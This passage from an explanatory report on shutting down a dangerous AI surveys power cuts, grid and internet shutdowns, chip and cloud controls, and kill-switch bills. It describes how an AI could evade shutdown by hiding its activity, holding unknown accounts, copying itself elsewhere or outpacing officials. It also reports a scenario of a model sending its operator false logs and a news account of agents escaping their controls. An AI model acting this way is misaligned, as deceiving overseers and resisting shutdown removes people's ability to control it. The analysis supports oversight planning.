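| Detect the problem | Developer or the company using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the building's equipment | Data center operator | The operator refuses or is unreachable, and a court order takes time |
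| Force network companies to disconnect the site | Network and building operators | One missed connection keeps the site online |
| Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues think officials would most want to cut power to a moderately dangerous system running on hardware they can identify. In their example, a company adapts a licensed model for cyber operations and runs it in rented data center space. The model breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals, while sending its operator false logs. The original developer doesn't control the machines, so it cannot turn the model off. If the companies involved don't act voluntarily, the researchers consider a court order the realistic route and a grid cut "at best a weak backstop".

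Their analysis covers US law and assumes that the AI can't quickly restart elsewhere. They consider a power cut unlikely to work if the AI can move to new machines faster than officials can find it and issue an order. They also point out that sites able to run a model are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than sites able to train one.

Backup power would keep some data centers running through a grid cut, but not all of them. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. Vincent (2026), in *Power First*, reports that companies are also turning on-site generation from a backup into a permanent supply. Rojas (2026), in *An Atlanta computing hall built for an estimated 304,279 chips*, describes a very large site with no backup generators or battery room, so a grid cut would stop it almost at once. The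 site relies on a local grid that engineers expect to supply it 99.99 percent of the time, which allows about 53 minutes of outage a year.

Scher and Thiergart describe an emergency shutdown as disconnecting both the main and the backup power supply. Inspectors could check the shutdown by measuring the site's power draw, including any power it generates itself, or perhaps by using thermal cameras. Unplugging a whole data center would also stop any hospital, bank or government computing there, so Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping important services away from AI chips. Operators could instead unplug only the AI servers, but someone would need access to the building.

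### RAND's study of global measures

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened human survival or the continuity of government. It leaves out power cuts to data centers because they are too localized for that scenario. Where the targets are known, however, it suggests cutting power to a group of data centers or a region rather than using an electromagnetic pulse, the most extreme option it considers.

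That option would mean exploding nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Even then, nobody knows how much equipment would fail, because ordinary buildings provide some shielding and data centers may provide more. The pulse might damage the power grid more than the chips, and people would lose electricity, communications and computers they needed for their own defense. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for an attack.

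Vermeer considers three ways of shutting down the internet and expects each to be difficult and incomplete:

- Stopping the exchange of routes between networks would require control of nearly all the largest network companies, many of them outside the United States.
- Shutting down the servers at the top of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numbers, might be easier because nine of the 12 operators are American. But stored copies would keep many addresses working for about a day, and an AI could use the numbers directly.
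- Disconnecting the physical links would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Losing the busiest would slow traffic, but satellites and private connections would still carry some of it.

An internet shutdown would also disrupt hospitals, banks and emergency services. Vermeer stresses that a shutdown could only contain an AI, which someone would still have to remove from each machine.

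The experiments described earlier suggest that a network shutdown would affect these systems unevenly. A model split between distant homes would stop producing text as soon as the connections failed. Sites training with DiLoCo could continue for a while but couldn't combine their work. A shutdown would be a poor substitute for a power cut against a machine with a full copy of a finished model, which would keep running the model even though people elsewhere couldn't reach it.

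Vermeer also considers specialized AI programs that would compete with the rogue AI for computing power or delete it. These seem more promising than the other options in the study, but nobody has shown that they would work or stay under control. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread worldwide, so governments should concentrate on prevention and plan with other countries in advance.

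Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider shutting down an AI fairly straightforward technically if it runs only in data centers. If it has spread to large numbers of personal computers, they are unsure whether shutdown is possible. They mention switching off parts of the electrical grid as one subject for further research. These are expert judgments about situations that have never occurred, and none of the three studies tested a shutdown.

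### The dispute over dispersal

Kryś and colleagues argue that distributed and decentralized training could make AI harder to control. Large data centers are visible and belong to a few companies, and spreading the work out makes it harder to detect. Rules that apply above a certain amount of training computation are also harder to enforce when no single provider sees the whole run. More people could also become able to develop capable models.

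They are mainly concerned about shutting down fully decentralized systems. They distinguish two kinds of central control: a single server that combines all the updates, and a single organization that assigns the work and manages the machines. A peer-to-peer network could operate without either. Its members would coordinate directly, check one another's work and replace machines that dropped out, so officials would have no obvious operator to hold responsible and no central machine to switch off.

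Such a network remains hypothetical, since the largest public runs have kept central services. Kryś and colleagues noted in mid-2025 that startups in the field had raised about $145 million and aimed to train models as good as OpenAI's o3 by the end of that year. Covenant-72B fell far short of that goal.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued against alarm in a 2025 Transformer article. Governments can track the chip purchases of the dozen or so companies with enough hardware for a frontier model, wherever the chips are. Cloud companies already keep records of who rents large amounts of computing and could share them with the authorities. If a company spreads out its chips, an electricity cut stops a smaller share of its computing, but an order to the owner can still cover all of it.

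Kryś and colleagues accept part of this reply. They expect the largest companies to stay ahead because those companies can adopt any improvement in decentralized training and apply it to far more chips. Epoch AI, which doubts that decentralized training will catch up this decade, thinks governments can regulate frontier training fairly easily while only a handful of large companies can afford it. But it also points out that rules enforced through large data centers can't control models small enough to train without them. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, argues that regulation that relies on detecting large clusters could miss distributed training, though such training would cost more.

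The dispute therefore depends partly on which models are dangerous. The reply is convincing for now if only the largest training runs create serious risks, but a decentralized network doesn't need to catch up to matter if a model several years behind the frontier can do serious harm. The type of training could also change the answer. Transformer's article warns that reinforcement learning could encourage companies to spread out, though Ege Erdil, the researcher it quotes on this, considers the effect highly uncertain.

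The reply is weaker for models that already exist, because a list of companies capable of frontier training doesn't include everyone who can download and run a model. A power cut to large data centers could end mass use of a model, but thousands of small installations, such as a few linked desktop computers, could still be running it.

Kryś and colleagues suggest that dispersal could also reduce the power of a few large companies and let people use private data for training without handing it over. But the properties that protect a system from an accidental blackout or a hostile government can also protect it from a legitimate shutdown order.

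### What else could stop a dispersed system

A dispersed system needs chips as well as electricity, and governments have more control over the supply of advanced chips because so few companies can make them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, names only TSMC, Samsung and Intel as makers of the most advanced chips as of 2023. The paper assesses 20 ways of controlling AI hardware and rates export controls as usable now. Export controls can limit how large a future network becomes, but they don't switch off chips that people already own.

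Chips with a built-in off switch could do that, but Ansari rates them as still needing research. The paper cites an estimate that such controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and that enough new chips would take another four years to come into use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. By then, other countries may be able to make competitive chips without the controls. Importing countries may also object to a switch that foreign governments can operate.

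Barnett and colleagues consider tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centers technically ready, but they give monitoring of consumer computers their lowest rating. They hope governments could exempt personal computers, unless advanced models have already spread or dangerous work requires very little computing. Controls on chip supply therefore work best against large training runs and are least effective against personal computers, which are also the hardest machines to shut down by cutting power.

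Closing a cloud account is a faster means of control and lets the provider stop every machine rented through it, even if the machines are in several countries. Ansari rates control of cloud access as usable now and requirements to verify customers' identities as feasible in the near term. These controls would matter a good deal for public training runs that rent their nodes or depend on a company's online storage, but they have no effect on hardware in someone's home. Colgan and colleagues also warn that an AI might hold accounts its operator doesn't know about.

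Network operators can isolate a site that still has power. That would stop it from contributing to a training run or serving remote users, but every company that connects the site would have to cooperate. Colgan and colleagues describe the available US legal powers as ill-suited to this, untested, or both. For a network of several hundred homes, officials would need to identify the homes and then persuade or compel their internet providers to disconnect them.

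The quickest way to shut down an AI is usually with its owner's cooperation. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI is working toward fully automatic shutdown procedures for severe problems, after its AI agents escaped their intended controls and together compromised the AI platform Hugging Face's systems. Axios also notes that a powerful AI runs on many computers, so companies are developing several layers of defense to stop the agents and shut down the resources they use.

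Owners may be unwilling to act, however. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we just pull the plug?* argues that companies are reluctant to switch off a source of revenue and have explained away earlier warning signs. A US bill introduced in July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The German broadcaster DW explains that the company would comply by disabling or slowing its own systems, without any physical switch. Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals focus on who should decide and leave out how to carry out the decision.

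Such orders also apply only within national borders. The UK government rejected a domestic kill switch in September 2026, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if people could still run or develop it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report. That objection is strongest for open-weight models, whose developers cannot recall the copies people already have. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question how far AI would have to spread before an off switch became infeasible.
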